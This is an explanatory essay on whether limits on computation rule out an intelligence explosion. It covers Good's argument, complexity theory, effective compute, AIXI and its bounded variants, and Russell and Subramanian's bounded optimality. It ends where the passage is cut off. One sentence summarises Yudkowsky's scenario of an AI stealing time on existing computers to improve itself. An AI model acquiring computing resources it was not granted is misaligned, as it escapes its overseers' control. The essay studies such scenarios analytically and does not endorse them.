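# Optimal Performance under Limited Computation and the Plausibility of an Intelligence Explosion

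## What do limits on computation have to do with an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), far beyond human level, in which AI improves AI. The idea dates from the early 1960s, and researchers still disagree about whether it could happen and how fast. Part of the disagreement is about computation. An AI system runs on a machine that performs a finite number of operations per second, and some problems take more operations than any machine could perform. Sceptics infer that self-improvement must soon require steeply increasing amounts of computation or reach a hard limit. Proponents answer that any limits are probably far above the capability of the human brain.

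### Good's argument

The best-known statement of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
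3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

The first three steps are close to true by definition. The argument can fail at step 4. If people built the machine, and the machine is a better designer than people, then it can presumably design something better than itself. But the new design might be only one per cent better and take a century of work. An explosion happens only if large improvements remain available at every round and each machine can find them with the resources it has. Good writes that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his paragraph doesn't argue for either condition.

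The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), isolated this assumption and named it the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine can build a successor 10% more capable than itself. Capability then compounds and exceeds 100 times the starting level after 49 generations. Now suppose the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Every machine still builds a better one, but capability levels off about 21% above where it began. Good's first three steps are compatible with both outcomes.

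Chalmers finds the thesis plausible, partly because small differences in ability among humans seem to produce large differences in what they design. Turing, for example, helped invent the computer, and an average person would not have. The example is weaker than it looks, because Turing worked when the theory of computing was new. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, sketches a sceptical position in which engineers build a machine equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, but it achieves much less than he did because the easy discoveries have already been made. Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument, although he thinks it more likely that people or machines would choose not to continue.

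A panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2008–09 reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, and some panellists wanted a better definition of the term.

### Agents, programs and machines

Much of the vagueness comes from the word "intelligence", and computer scientists have more precise terms. An agent is a system that perceives and acts in some environment, according to *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, compiled in about 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The environment is everything the agent perceives and acts upon. The agent's program is the set of instructions that determines its next action from what it has perceived so far. A performance measure scores what then happens.

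In timed chess, the environment is the board, the opponent and the clock, and the performance measure might be the share of games won. A program that examined every possible continuation would choose perfect moves if it had enough time, but on any real machine it would lose every game because its time would run out before it made its first move.

The unbounded optimum is the best performance possible in an environment when computation is unlimited. Its standard formal account is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an agent that no computer can run. The bounded optimum is the best performance that any program can reach on a given machine in a given class of environments. An AI trying to improve AI could work on better programs, which bring a machine closer to its bounded optimum, or on better machines, which can raise that optimum.

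### Solvable in principle, out of reach in practice

Playing chess perfectly is one of many problems that a machine could solve given enough time, but the time needed is absurdly long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computational Complexity Theory* works through a simpler example with whole numbers. Euclid's algorithm checks whether two numbers share a factor greater than 1 by dividing one by the other, then repeating with the divisor and the remainder. It takes at most about five divisions per decimal digit, so a pair of 20-digit numbers takes no more than 100. Trial division, the crudest way to find a factor of a single number, tries every smaller number in turn. For a 20-digit number that can take $10^{20}$ divisions, or about 3,000 years on a computer doing a billion a second.

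Both methods always reach the right answer eventually, but the work grows at different rates. For each extra digit, Euclid's algorithm needs five more divisions, while trial division needs ten times as many as before. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. It runs in exponential time if each unit of extra length multiplies the number of steps by a roughly constant factor, as with $2^n$. Theorists treat polynomial time as the rough boundary of what is feasible.

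A machine ten times faster lets trial division handle numbers only one digit longer, but a better program does far more. If a number has factors other than 1 and itself, at least one of them is no larger than its square root, so the search can stop there. For a 20-digit number, that leaves $10^{10}$ divisions and cuts the time from 3,000 years to ten seconds on the same machine. The time still grows exponentially with the number of digits, though, and a 40-digit number again takes 3,000 years. Both sides of the argument about an intelligence explosion can find support in this example, because a better algorithm sometimes brings enormous gains without faster hardware, yet can still leave the time growing exponentially.

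Step counts of this kind usually describe the worst case. A problem's worst-case complexity is how the running time needed for its hardest inputs grows with their size. An agent may rarely encounter those inputs.

Many practical problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false in a way that makes the formula true. Checking one setting is quick, but $n$ variables have $2^n$ settings. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. SAT is NP-hard, and so are versions of many tasks in scheduling and logistics.

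Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem. Most theorists believe that none exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. In the blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch gives two reasons for this belief: many people have tried and failed to find such a method, and a fast method for SAT would give fast methods for every other problem in NP. He finds the second reason more persuasive, but says that neither is a proof.

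Beliefs of this sort can turn out to be false. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$ (explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an AI-generated proof. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method, found by an internal Claude model, whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$. P versus NP remains open, because running times of this form can still grow faster than every polynomial.

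The refutation does not yet make any formula easier to solve in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the better version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting one by one on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer's memory could hold. Complexity results describe how the required computation grows as inputs become ever larger. Taken alone, they do not determine how hard a problem is at a size of practical interest, which weakens pessimists' arguments from complexity as much as optimists'.

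### Effective compute

The square-root trick had the same effect as making a machine ten billion times faster. AI researchers use a measure called effective compute to put such gains on the same scale as gains from better chips. Compute is the amount of computation available or used, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, relative to a fixed baseline. If a new training method matches the baseline method's performance with a quarter of the operations, then $10^{25}$ FLOP spent with the new method count as $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of effective compute.

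Hardware contributes through more chips, faster chips and longer runs, and software through better algorithms and training methods. The Future of Life Institute's survey of research questions cites a 2013 study by Katja Grace, who found that in six areas progress in algorithms had been nearly as significant as progress in hardware. That result is old and covers few fields, and software efficiency is hard to measure. The square-root trick cuts the work by a factor of ten for a two-digit number and by a factor of ten billion for a 20-digit one, so an efficiency figure applies only to a particular task at a particular scale.

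Software improvements can also take effect faster than hardware improvements. A lab can copy a better program to all its machines within hours, but it has to wait for factories to make more or better chips. In Yudkowsky's fastest scenario, an AI first rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on existing computers, and builds new hardware only after those gains run out.

### Four questions

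Arguments from the limits of computation tend to run together four questions, and an answer to one seldom settles another.

Performance has a ceiling in some settings, since no chess program can win more than all its games. Whether general intelligence has one is less clear. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, considered a "ceiling" that would leave machines fast but uninspired by the standards of gifted humans, and thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. He also wondered whether a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, would become impossible to organise, as firms and countries can when they grow too large. Chalmers accepts that physics and the principles of computation may impose some limit.

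A limit on intelligence a thousand times above human ability would not prevent a hundredfold rise. Chalmers sees little reason to think that human cognition is close to the limit, and thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it. Good suggested that brain size may be constrained because a larger head might make a person top-heavy. If he was right, human intelligence stopped increasing for a reason that doesn't apply to machines. But this is a guess about anatomy, and it gives no estimate of how far the limit is above human ability.

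Even if performance has no ceiling, raising it may take impractical amounts of computation. Yudkowsky calls one such case the "intelligence fizzle". In this scenario, most interesting tasks take exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance, so an amount of work $w$ yields an improvement of only $\log(w)$. Adding the improvement back into the work gives $\log(w + \log(w))$. With $w$ at 1,000 and logarithms to base 2, the result rises from 9.97 to 9.98, and further rounds add almost nothing. As evidence against this scenario, Yudkowsky points out that the evolutionary step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and the improvements that are hard for natural selection need not be the ones that are hard for engineers.

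Whether each improvement shortens the time to the next depends on whether researchers' speed grows faster than the work each improvement requires. Suppose AI researchers double their own working speed in two years, and each further doubling takes the same amount of work. The next doubling then takes one year, the one after that six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion, and notes that physical limits would cut it short. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the extra speed exactly offsets the extra work, and every doubling takes two years. If it takes three times as much work, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, and progress slows. An explosion is therefore possible even if the work per doubling increases, as long as speed increases faster. Economists' growth models make this comparison precise, and allow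 for a possible shortage of computers for running experiments.

An AI's rate of self-improvement would also depend on the delays between rounds of improvement. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If all of them had emerged immediately and the multiplication factor had been the same, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that had to wait for a new chip factory at each round would improve far more slowly than one that could apply its discoveries immediately, even if both gained the same amount per round.

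The Future of Life Institute's survey already listed a version of this problem, the question of how self-improvement depends on intelligence, parallel computation and serial depth. Parallel computation means doing many calculations at the same time. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculations in which each depends on the result of the one before. A million copies of an AI researcher can divide up work that splits into independent pieces, but they cannot shorten such a chain.

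The survey pointed to evidence from mathematics, where people have recorded their progress for millennia. One analysis it cites put the half-life of an open conjecture at roughly 100 years for human mathematicians. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) recounts that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems in a single night in October 2026. Its AI had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it was given. The count of solved problems does not show how much of the progress came from a more able system and how much from more parallel attempts or longer chains of reasoning.

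## What would the best possible agent be if computation were free?

An engineer with unlimited computation could easily write a program that plays perfect chess, but still wouldn't know how to build an agent that drives a car or survives in the wild. Hutter (2003) explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that this is because nobody has stated those problems precisely. A chess program has the rules, but a driver doesn't know in advance how the other drivers, the road surface or the brakes will behave. A theory of the best possible agent therefore has to cover both how the agent learns about an unfamiliar environment and how it acts on what it learns.

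### Predicting an unknown sequence

Hutter took the learning part from Ray Solomonoff, who published a general theory of prediction in 1964. In the simplest case, a predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time, and has to guess the next bit. This is hard because many rules fit any finite sequence. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Hutter, gives the example of the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule $2k$ makes the next number 10, but $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and makes the next one 58. Most people answer 10 because $2k$ is simpler, and philosophers call this preference for simple explanations Occam's razor.

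Solomonoff made "simpler" precise by treating every computer program as a hypothesis about the source of the sequence. His theory assumes a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and never runs out of memory. Each program is a string of bits, and a program of $\ell$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$, the probability of producing exactly that string by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of seeing a sequence that starts with $x$ is then the total weight of the programs whose output starts with $x$:

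$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U(p)=x*$ means that the machine $U$, running program $p$, prints output that begins with $x$. To predict the next bit, the predictor drops every program whose output doesn't match the sequence so far. It then compares the total weight of the remaining programs that print 0 next with the total weight of those that print 1.

This method makes few mistakes. Suppose the shortest program that prints the sequence is 1,000 bits long. Whenever the predictor is wrong, the programs that made the same wrong prediction hold at least half of the remaining weight, and they drop out. Each mistake therefore at least halves the total weight, which starts at no more than 1. The total can't fall below $2^{-1000}$, the weight of the correct program, because that program never drops out. So the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the sequence goes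 on forever.

Hutter gives a similar bound for random sources, such as a biased coin. The bound depends on the source's Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, which is the length of the shortest program that computes its true probabilities. The expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities, summed over infinitely many predictions, total at most about $0.35K$ plus a constant, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

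### From prediction to action

A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but an agent's actions change what it sees next. Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory to cover actions in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which appeared in 2000, and named the resulting agent AIXI. In each cycle the agent takes an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$ and a numerical reward $r$. An environment is now a program that takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. AIXI maximises its expected total reward up to a final cycle $m$. In cycle $k$ it chooses

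$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all the environment programs $q$ that would produce one complete history, past and future. The bracket before it holds the reward that the agent would collect in that history from now on. The alternating sums and maxima then work backwards from the final cycle, averaging over what the environment might return and picking the agent's best action at each step. The agent therefore takes the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over every computable environment that fits its experience, giving shorter programs more weight and assuming that it will keep choosing actions in the same way.

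Suppose only two programs fit an agent's experience, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so the agent gives it a probability of 0.8 and the longer one 0.2. In each cycle, the agent can pull one of two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 0.6 under both programs. The right lever gives a reward of 0 under the shorter program and 1 under the longer.

With one cycle to go, the right lever is worth only 0.2 on average, so the agent should pull the left one. With ten cycles to go, pulling the left lever every time brings 6. Trying the right lever once would reveal which program is true. With probability 0.2 the agent would then collect 10 in total, and with probability 0.8 it would go back to the left lever and collect 5.4. The average is 6.32, which is more than 6, so the agent should try the right lever first. AIXI has no separate rule for exploration,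 because the formula already includes the value of finding things out.

### A scale with AIXI at the top

*Universal Intelligence* defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turns the definition into a number:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the rule that turns its history into its next action. $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The Legg-Hutter score is a weighted sum of these expected rewards, with more weight on simpler environments.

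Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, gets a very low score because it excels in one complicated environment and fails in all the simple ones. An agent that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher. It would still do badly on a playground slide where resting at the bottom brings a small reward now, while climbing brings nothing now and a much larger reward in the next cycle. An agent that plans two cycles ahead would climb, and scores higher still.

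AIXI gets the maximum Legg-Hutter score almost by definition. Apart from a scaling factor, an agent's score is the reward it can expect in an environment drawn at random, with simpler environments given more weight, and AIXI is the agent that maximises expected reward under such weights. (AIXI's formula counts every program for an environment, while the Legg-Hutter measure counts only the shortest, so their weights differ slightly. The argument holds as long as both use the same ones.) In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) later considered whether the existence of a maximum rules out an intelligence explosion.

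### How much depends on the weights

*Universal Intelligence* uses Occam's razor to justify the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects this justification. The theory also doesn't specify which universal machine to use, which is a technical problem because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, just as the length of a text depends on its language.

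For pure prediction, the choice of universal machine matters little. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs using a translator program of fixed length. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, switching machines raises the bound on the number of mistakes by at most 1,000, even over an infinite sequence.

AIXI has no such protection, as Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They start with any computable policy, however foolish, and choose a machine that gives a large weight to one environment. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment looks exactly like the usual mixture of environments. After the first deviation, it gives zero reward forever. An agent could learn that it is not in this environment only by deviating, and AIXI never deviates while the reward it expects from following the policy is above a small threshold.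 If the threshold is 0.01, on a scale where the best possible average reward is 1, AIXI would keep following a policy that it expected to earn 0.02.

This AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the Legg-Hutter scale when measured with a different machine's weights, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of weights. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. But Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class of environments includes all computable ones, so this property doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies.

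Defenders of AIXI can fairly object that these machines are contrived. One of them, which makes all actions look equally good to the agent, has no program shorter than the agent's lifetime in cycles. But nobody has found a principled way to separate natural machines from contrived ones. A more practical remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a time as if it were the true one. Leike and Hutter accept that AIXI may remain a "gold standard", but only relative to a chosen machine. So even with free computation, "the best possible agent" has a definite meaning only after someone has decided how much weight to give each environment.

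### Why no computer can run AIXI

Calculating AIXI's weights exactly requires identifying which programs eventually reproduce the agent's history. Some programs run forever without printing the next symbol, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. A computer can approximate the weights by running every program for longer and longer and adding each program's weight once its output matches the history. Hutter notes that the chosen action eventually settles on the right one, but that convergence is extremely slow and nobody can tell when it has happened. The intelligence measure can't be computed exactly either, so a practical test would have to approximate it, as Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

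No computer program can predict every computable sequence, however clever its design. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves this by construction. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can generate a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. This sequence is computable, and the program gets every bit wrong.

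A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must have a complexity of at least about $n$. This is because the program that generates the sequence built to defeat a predictor is only slightly longer than the predictor. If the predictor were much simpler than $n$, that sequence would also have complexity below $n$, so the predictor would have to learn a sequence that it always gets wrong. Solomonoff's short formula is exempt from the theorem only because no program computes it. Legg extends the result to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

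The theorem doesn't show that better AI always requires more complicated programs, because the sequences that force a predictor to be complex take an enormous amount of computation to generate. A single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the first $n$ bits in fewer than $2^n$ steps, for all large $n$. After seeing $n$ bits, the predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and predicts the next bit from the first program that matches the sequence so far. After only 100 bits, a single prediction could take about $10^{60}$ steps. So a short program could learn almost any sequence that a real process is likely to generate, but it would take impractically long. Real machines may need long programs mainly because long programs can be faster.

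Legg also proves that above some level of complexity, no proof can establish that a particular predictor can learn every sequence up to that level. He estimates the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable formal systems, and concludes that developing very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. This would be an obstacle for an AI that adopted a successor only after proving how general it was, but not for one that tested its successors, as engineers do.

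### Searching for the fastest program

No computer can run AIXI, but a computer can search for good programs among those it can run. In 1973 Leonid Levin proposed a search method for problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as factoring a number. As *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains, Levin search runs all programs in parallel, gives a program of $\ell$ bits a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of the computing time, and checks each output until one is correct. If some program $p$ finds a solution in time $T$, including the time for checking, then Levin search finds one in time at most $2^{\ell(p)} \cdot T$, without anyone knowing $p$ in advance.

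The factor $2^{\ell(p)}$ stays the same however large the problem gets, so theorists call it a constant and often ignore it. By that standard, Levin search is as good as the best program anyone could write. For example, if any program can find solutions to SAT formulas in polynomial time, Levin search already does so for every formula that has a solution. But the constant is usually too large for practical use. If the best program is 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, Levin search can be $10^{30}$ times slower. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ operations a second would then need about 40,000 years to do the equivalent of one step of that program.

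Hutter found a way to remove the large multiplying factor. The main idea, as *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains, is to search through proofs instead of programs. His algorithm does three things at once:

- It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for ones which establish that some program solves the problem within a stated time bound.
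- It spends another 10% calculating those time bounds for the input at hand.
- It spends the remaining 80% running whichever program has the lowest bound so far.

For any program $p$ that provably solves the problem within a time bound $t_p(x)$ on input $x$, the total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

where $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the bound, and $d_p$ and $c_p$ don't depend on the input. Take the multiplication of two $n \times n$ tables of numbers. The textbook method needs about $2n^3$ steps, and Hutter cites a better one that needs a multiple of $n^{2.81}$. Nobody knows whether a method exists that needs only a multiple of $n^2 \log n$. If it does, and has a proof, then Hutter's algorithm already matches it to within a factor of about five on large enough tables.

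"Large enough" hides the size of the constant $c_p$, which is the number of steps needed to check every possible proof up to the length of the right one. For a proof of $L$ bits, this is about $40 \cdot 2^{L+1} \cdot L^2$ steps, ignoring a further factor that the analysis doesn't specify. A proof of 1,000 bits would fit into 125 characters, far too few for most interesting theorems, and already requires about $10^{309}$ steps. Hutter points out that the algorithm can store its progress, so it has to do this search only once, but no computer could finish it even once. He also presents his result as a warning about the notation that theorists use to hide constants, in which $10^{42}$ counts as the same as 1.

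Hutter's algorithm gets around Blum's speed-up theorem only by ignoring programs whose correctness has no proof. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program. For each program that solves such a problem, another is faster on all but finitely many inputs, and the speed-up can be enormous, for example from $2^T$ steps to $T$.

Endless speed-ups would be of little use to an AI that improves itself. Blum constructed his problems specially for the theorem. The faster programs keep getting longer, no algorithm can list them in order, and each may run faster than the one before it only on inputs too large to occur in practice. A machine with a finite memory can also hold only finitely many programs, so for any given task on that machine, at least one of them is the best.

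### AIXItl

Hutter's AIXItl applies a similar search to whole agents. It is a version of AIXI with two limits: $l$, the maximum length of a program in bits, and $t$, the maximum number of steps that a program may take per cycle. Hutter describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Generate every possible proof up to some maximum length. Keep each program that has a proof that it never overestimates its own expected reward.
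2. Discard the programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for up to $t$ steps. Each outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it expects.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate.

The proofs in step 1 are needed because otherwise a program that always predicted the maximum reward for itself would be chosen every time. AIXItl performs at least as well as any program within the limits that has such a proof, if performance means the reward that a program can be proved to guarantee. Hutter compares the idea to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually writes Shakespeare, with the important addition of a way to recognise which monkey has done it.

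AIXItl takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle. If $l$ is 1,000 bits, that is about $10^{301}$ steps even if each program runs for only one step. Seth Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that all the matter in the observable universe could have performed at most about $10^{120}$ operations over its whole history, because quantum mechanics limits a system's operations per second in proportion to its energy. AIXItl would need $10^{181}$ times as many for a single cycle. Even with one step per program, $10^{120}$ operations would complete one cycle only for programs of up to about 399 bits, or 50 characters, while a large language model takes up trillions of bits.

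This calculation leaves out the initial search for proofs, which Hutter expects to take far more computation than the cycles. AIXItl also has weaknesses that more computation might not fix. It can miss a program that acts well but lacks a good estimate of its reward that can be proved. It may also switch programs halfway through a plan, so that one program has to continue what another started. Like AIXI, it depends on the choice of machine, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs weights that stop it from taking any action at all.

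The figure of $10^{301}$ applies to trying every program. A better search may need to try only a tiny fraction of them, so the figure doesn't show that good programs are practically impossible to find. Hutter suggests replacing the blind search for proofs with a more capable theorem prover, and notes that researchers have used versions of Levin search to solve some fairly difficult machine learning problems. Neural network training finds programs vastly longer than 1,000 bits by making many small adjustments instead of listing all the possibilities, but it doesn't guarantee that the result is close to the best. A later design called the Gödel machine still uses proofs, but applies them to changes in its own code.

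### An agent that can break any code

We can learn little about real machines from the unbounded optimum, as encryption shows. RSA encrypts messages with a public key, a large number that is the product of two primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. Hutter observes that AIXI would find this task easy, because the rule "factor the key, then decrypt" is a short program and so takes little experience to learn. Factoring a large key might take longer than the age of the universe, but AIXI's formula counts only cycles of interaction and treats the computation between them as free.

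Suppose an environment rewards an agent for each message it decrypts. The unbounded optimum is close to the maximum reward. If no fast method of factoring exists, the best program on any real machine gets almost no reward. If one does exist, the best program may do nearly as well as AIXI. The unbounded optimum is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which is true.

AIXI gives "the best possible agent" an exact definition once the weights are chosen. Hutter considers this an advance because it reduces the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions", and he hopes that researchers will derive practical methods from it. Approximations of AIXI for restricted kinds of environment have learned to play simple games, including a version of Pac-Man. But whether an AI could rapidly improve itself depends largely on the computational questions that the definition leaves out.

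## What is the best that a limited machine can do?

AIXI's formula assumes unlimited computation, so it is little help in choosing a program for a real computer. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian instead asked which of the programs that a given machine can run does best in the environments it will face. They called such a program bounded-optimal.

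### Programs that a machine can run in time

An agent function is a rule that gives the agent's action at every moment, for everything it might have perceived up to then. It does not include a method for working out those actions. The action can be to do nothing, for example while the agent is still thinking.

A program defines an agent function only when some machine runs it. Russell and Subramanian treat a machine $M$ as a fixed interpreter. In each time step, $M$ takes the program, the program's current memory and the latest percept (what the agent perceives at that moment), executes a limited number of instructions, and returns an updated memory and an action. If the program hasn't reached a decision by the end of the step, the machine does nothing or repeats its last action.

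Let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the finite set of programs that $M$ can run, and $\mathrm{Agent}(l, M)$ the agent function that results from running program $l$ on $M$. The same program on a faster machine usually gives a different agent function, because its actions come sooner. The feasible agent functions are the ones that some program can produce on the machine:

$$\mathrm{Feasible}(M) = \{\, f \mid f = \mathrm{Agent}(l, M) \text{ for some } l \in \mathcal{L}_M \,\}$$

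The feasible functions are a much smaller set than the computable functions. A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output, but feasible only if some program returns it at the right time.

A performance measure gives each possible history of an environment $E$ a score, and $V(f, E)$ is the score of the history that results when the agent follows $f$. If the agent might face any of a set $\mathbf{E}$ of environments, the designer gives each one a probability $p(E)$ and takes the average:

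$$V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, V(\mathrm{Agent}(l, M), E)$$

We can now write the two optima side by side:

$$f_{\mathrm{opt}} = \arg\max_{f} V(f, \mathbf{E}) \qquad\qquad l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

The left side is perfect rationality, where $f$ can be any agent function, and its value is the unbounded optimum. The right side is bounded optimality, where the choice is among programs for one machine, $M$. The bounded optimum can't exceed the unbounded one, because every program on $M$ produces some agent function.

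Russell and Subramanian's example is tournament chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which is $2^{26}$ bits. That memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a tiny fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one has the highest expected score against a given population of grandmasters. A program that searches every line of play to the end is not the best one, because it might take $10^{50}$ times too long. Russell and Subramanian call such a program calculatively rational, meaning that it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started thinking.

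An AI that rewrites its own software, while its machine and tasks stay the same, can never perform better than the bounded optimum. This limit follows only from the number of programs being finite, so we can't infer from it how far below the optimum today's software is.

A group of limited agents can end up better off than a group of unlimited ones, even though a single agent in a fixed environment never gains from having less computation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If unlimited players play a fixed number of rounds, betrayal is their only equilibrium strategy. But Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem of Abraham Neyman's showing that an almost fully cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is limited to a simple machine whose number of internal states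 is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

### A task with a deadline

Suppose an agent has two methods for answering questions. Rule A takes 1 second and is right 60% of the time. Search B takes 3 seconds and is right 95% of the time. Half the questions must be answered within 2 seconds and half within 5, and a late answer scores nothing.

Using A every time scores 0.60. Using B every time scores only 0.475, because B misses every short deadline. A program that first checks the deadline, and then uses A for short questions and B for long ones, scores $0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.775$, assuming that the check takes almost no time. With only these two methods, no program does better on this machine. Now double the machine's speed, so that B takes 1.5 seconds:

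| Program | Original machine | Machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| A for every question | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B for every question | 0.475 | 0.95 |
| A for 2-second questions, B for 5-second questions | 0.775 | 0.775 |

The program that performs worst on the original machine performs best on the faster one. The program that used to be best still uses A for the short questions, so it gains nothing from the faster machine until somebody rewrites it.

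The gains from speed are also uneven. A machine 40% faster than the original does no better, because B would still take just over 2 seconds. At 50% faster, B meets every deadline and the best score rises to 0.95. With only these two methods, more speed adds nothing further. If a third method took 20 seconds on the original machine and was right 99% of the time, speed would start to help again once the machine was four times as fast as the original.

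Russell and Subramanian proved which program is best in several cases of this kind, for a machine that runs ready-made methods one after another. If the program knows the deadline, it should run only the most accurate method that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second lowers the answer's value by a fixed amount, it should run the method with the highest accuracy after subtracting the loss for its running time. Suppose method A takes one second and has an accuracy of 0.60, while method B takes three seconds and has an accuracy of 0.95. If the loss is 0.1 per second, B is worth 0.65 and A 0.50, so the program should run B. If the loss is 0.2 per second, A is worth 0.40 and B 0.35, so it should run A.

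If the program doesn't know the deadline in advance, running several methods in sequence can be better than running any single one. Their machine keeps the best answer so far and acts on it when it receives a signal that time is up. Running A and then B on such a machine also scores 0.775, since A finishes after 1 second and B after 4.

### Sorting letters

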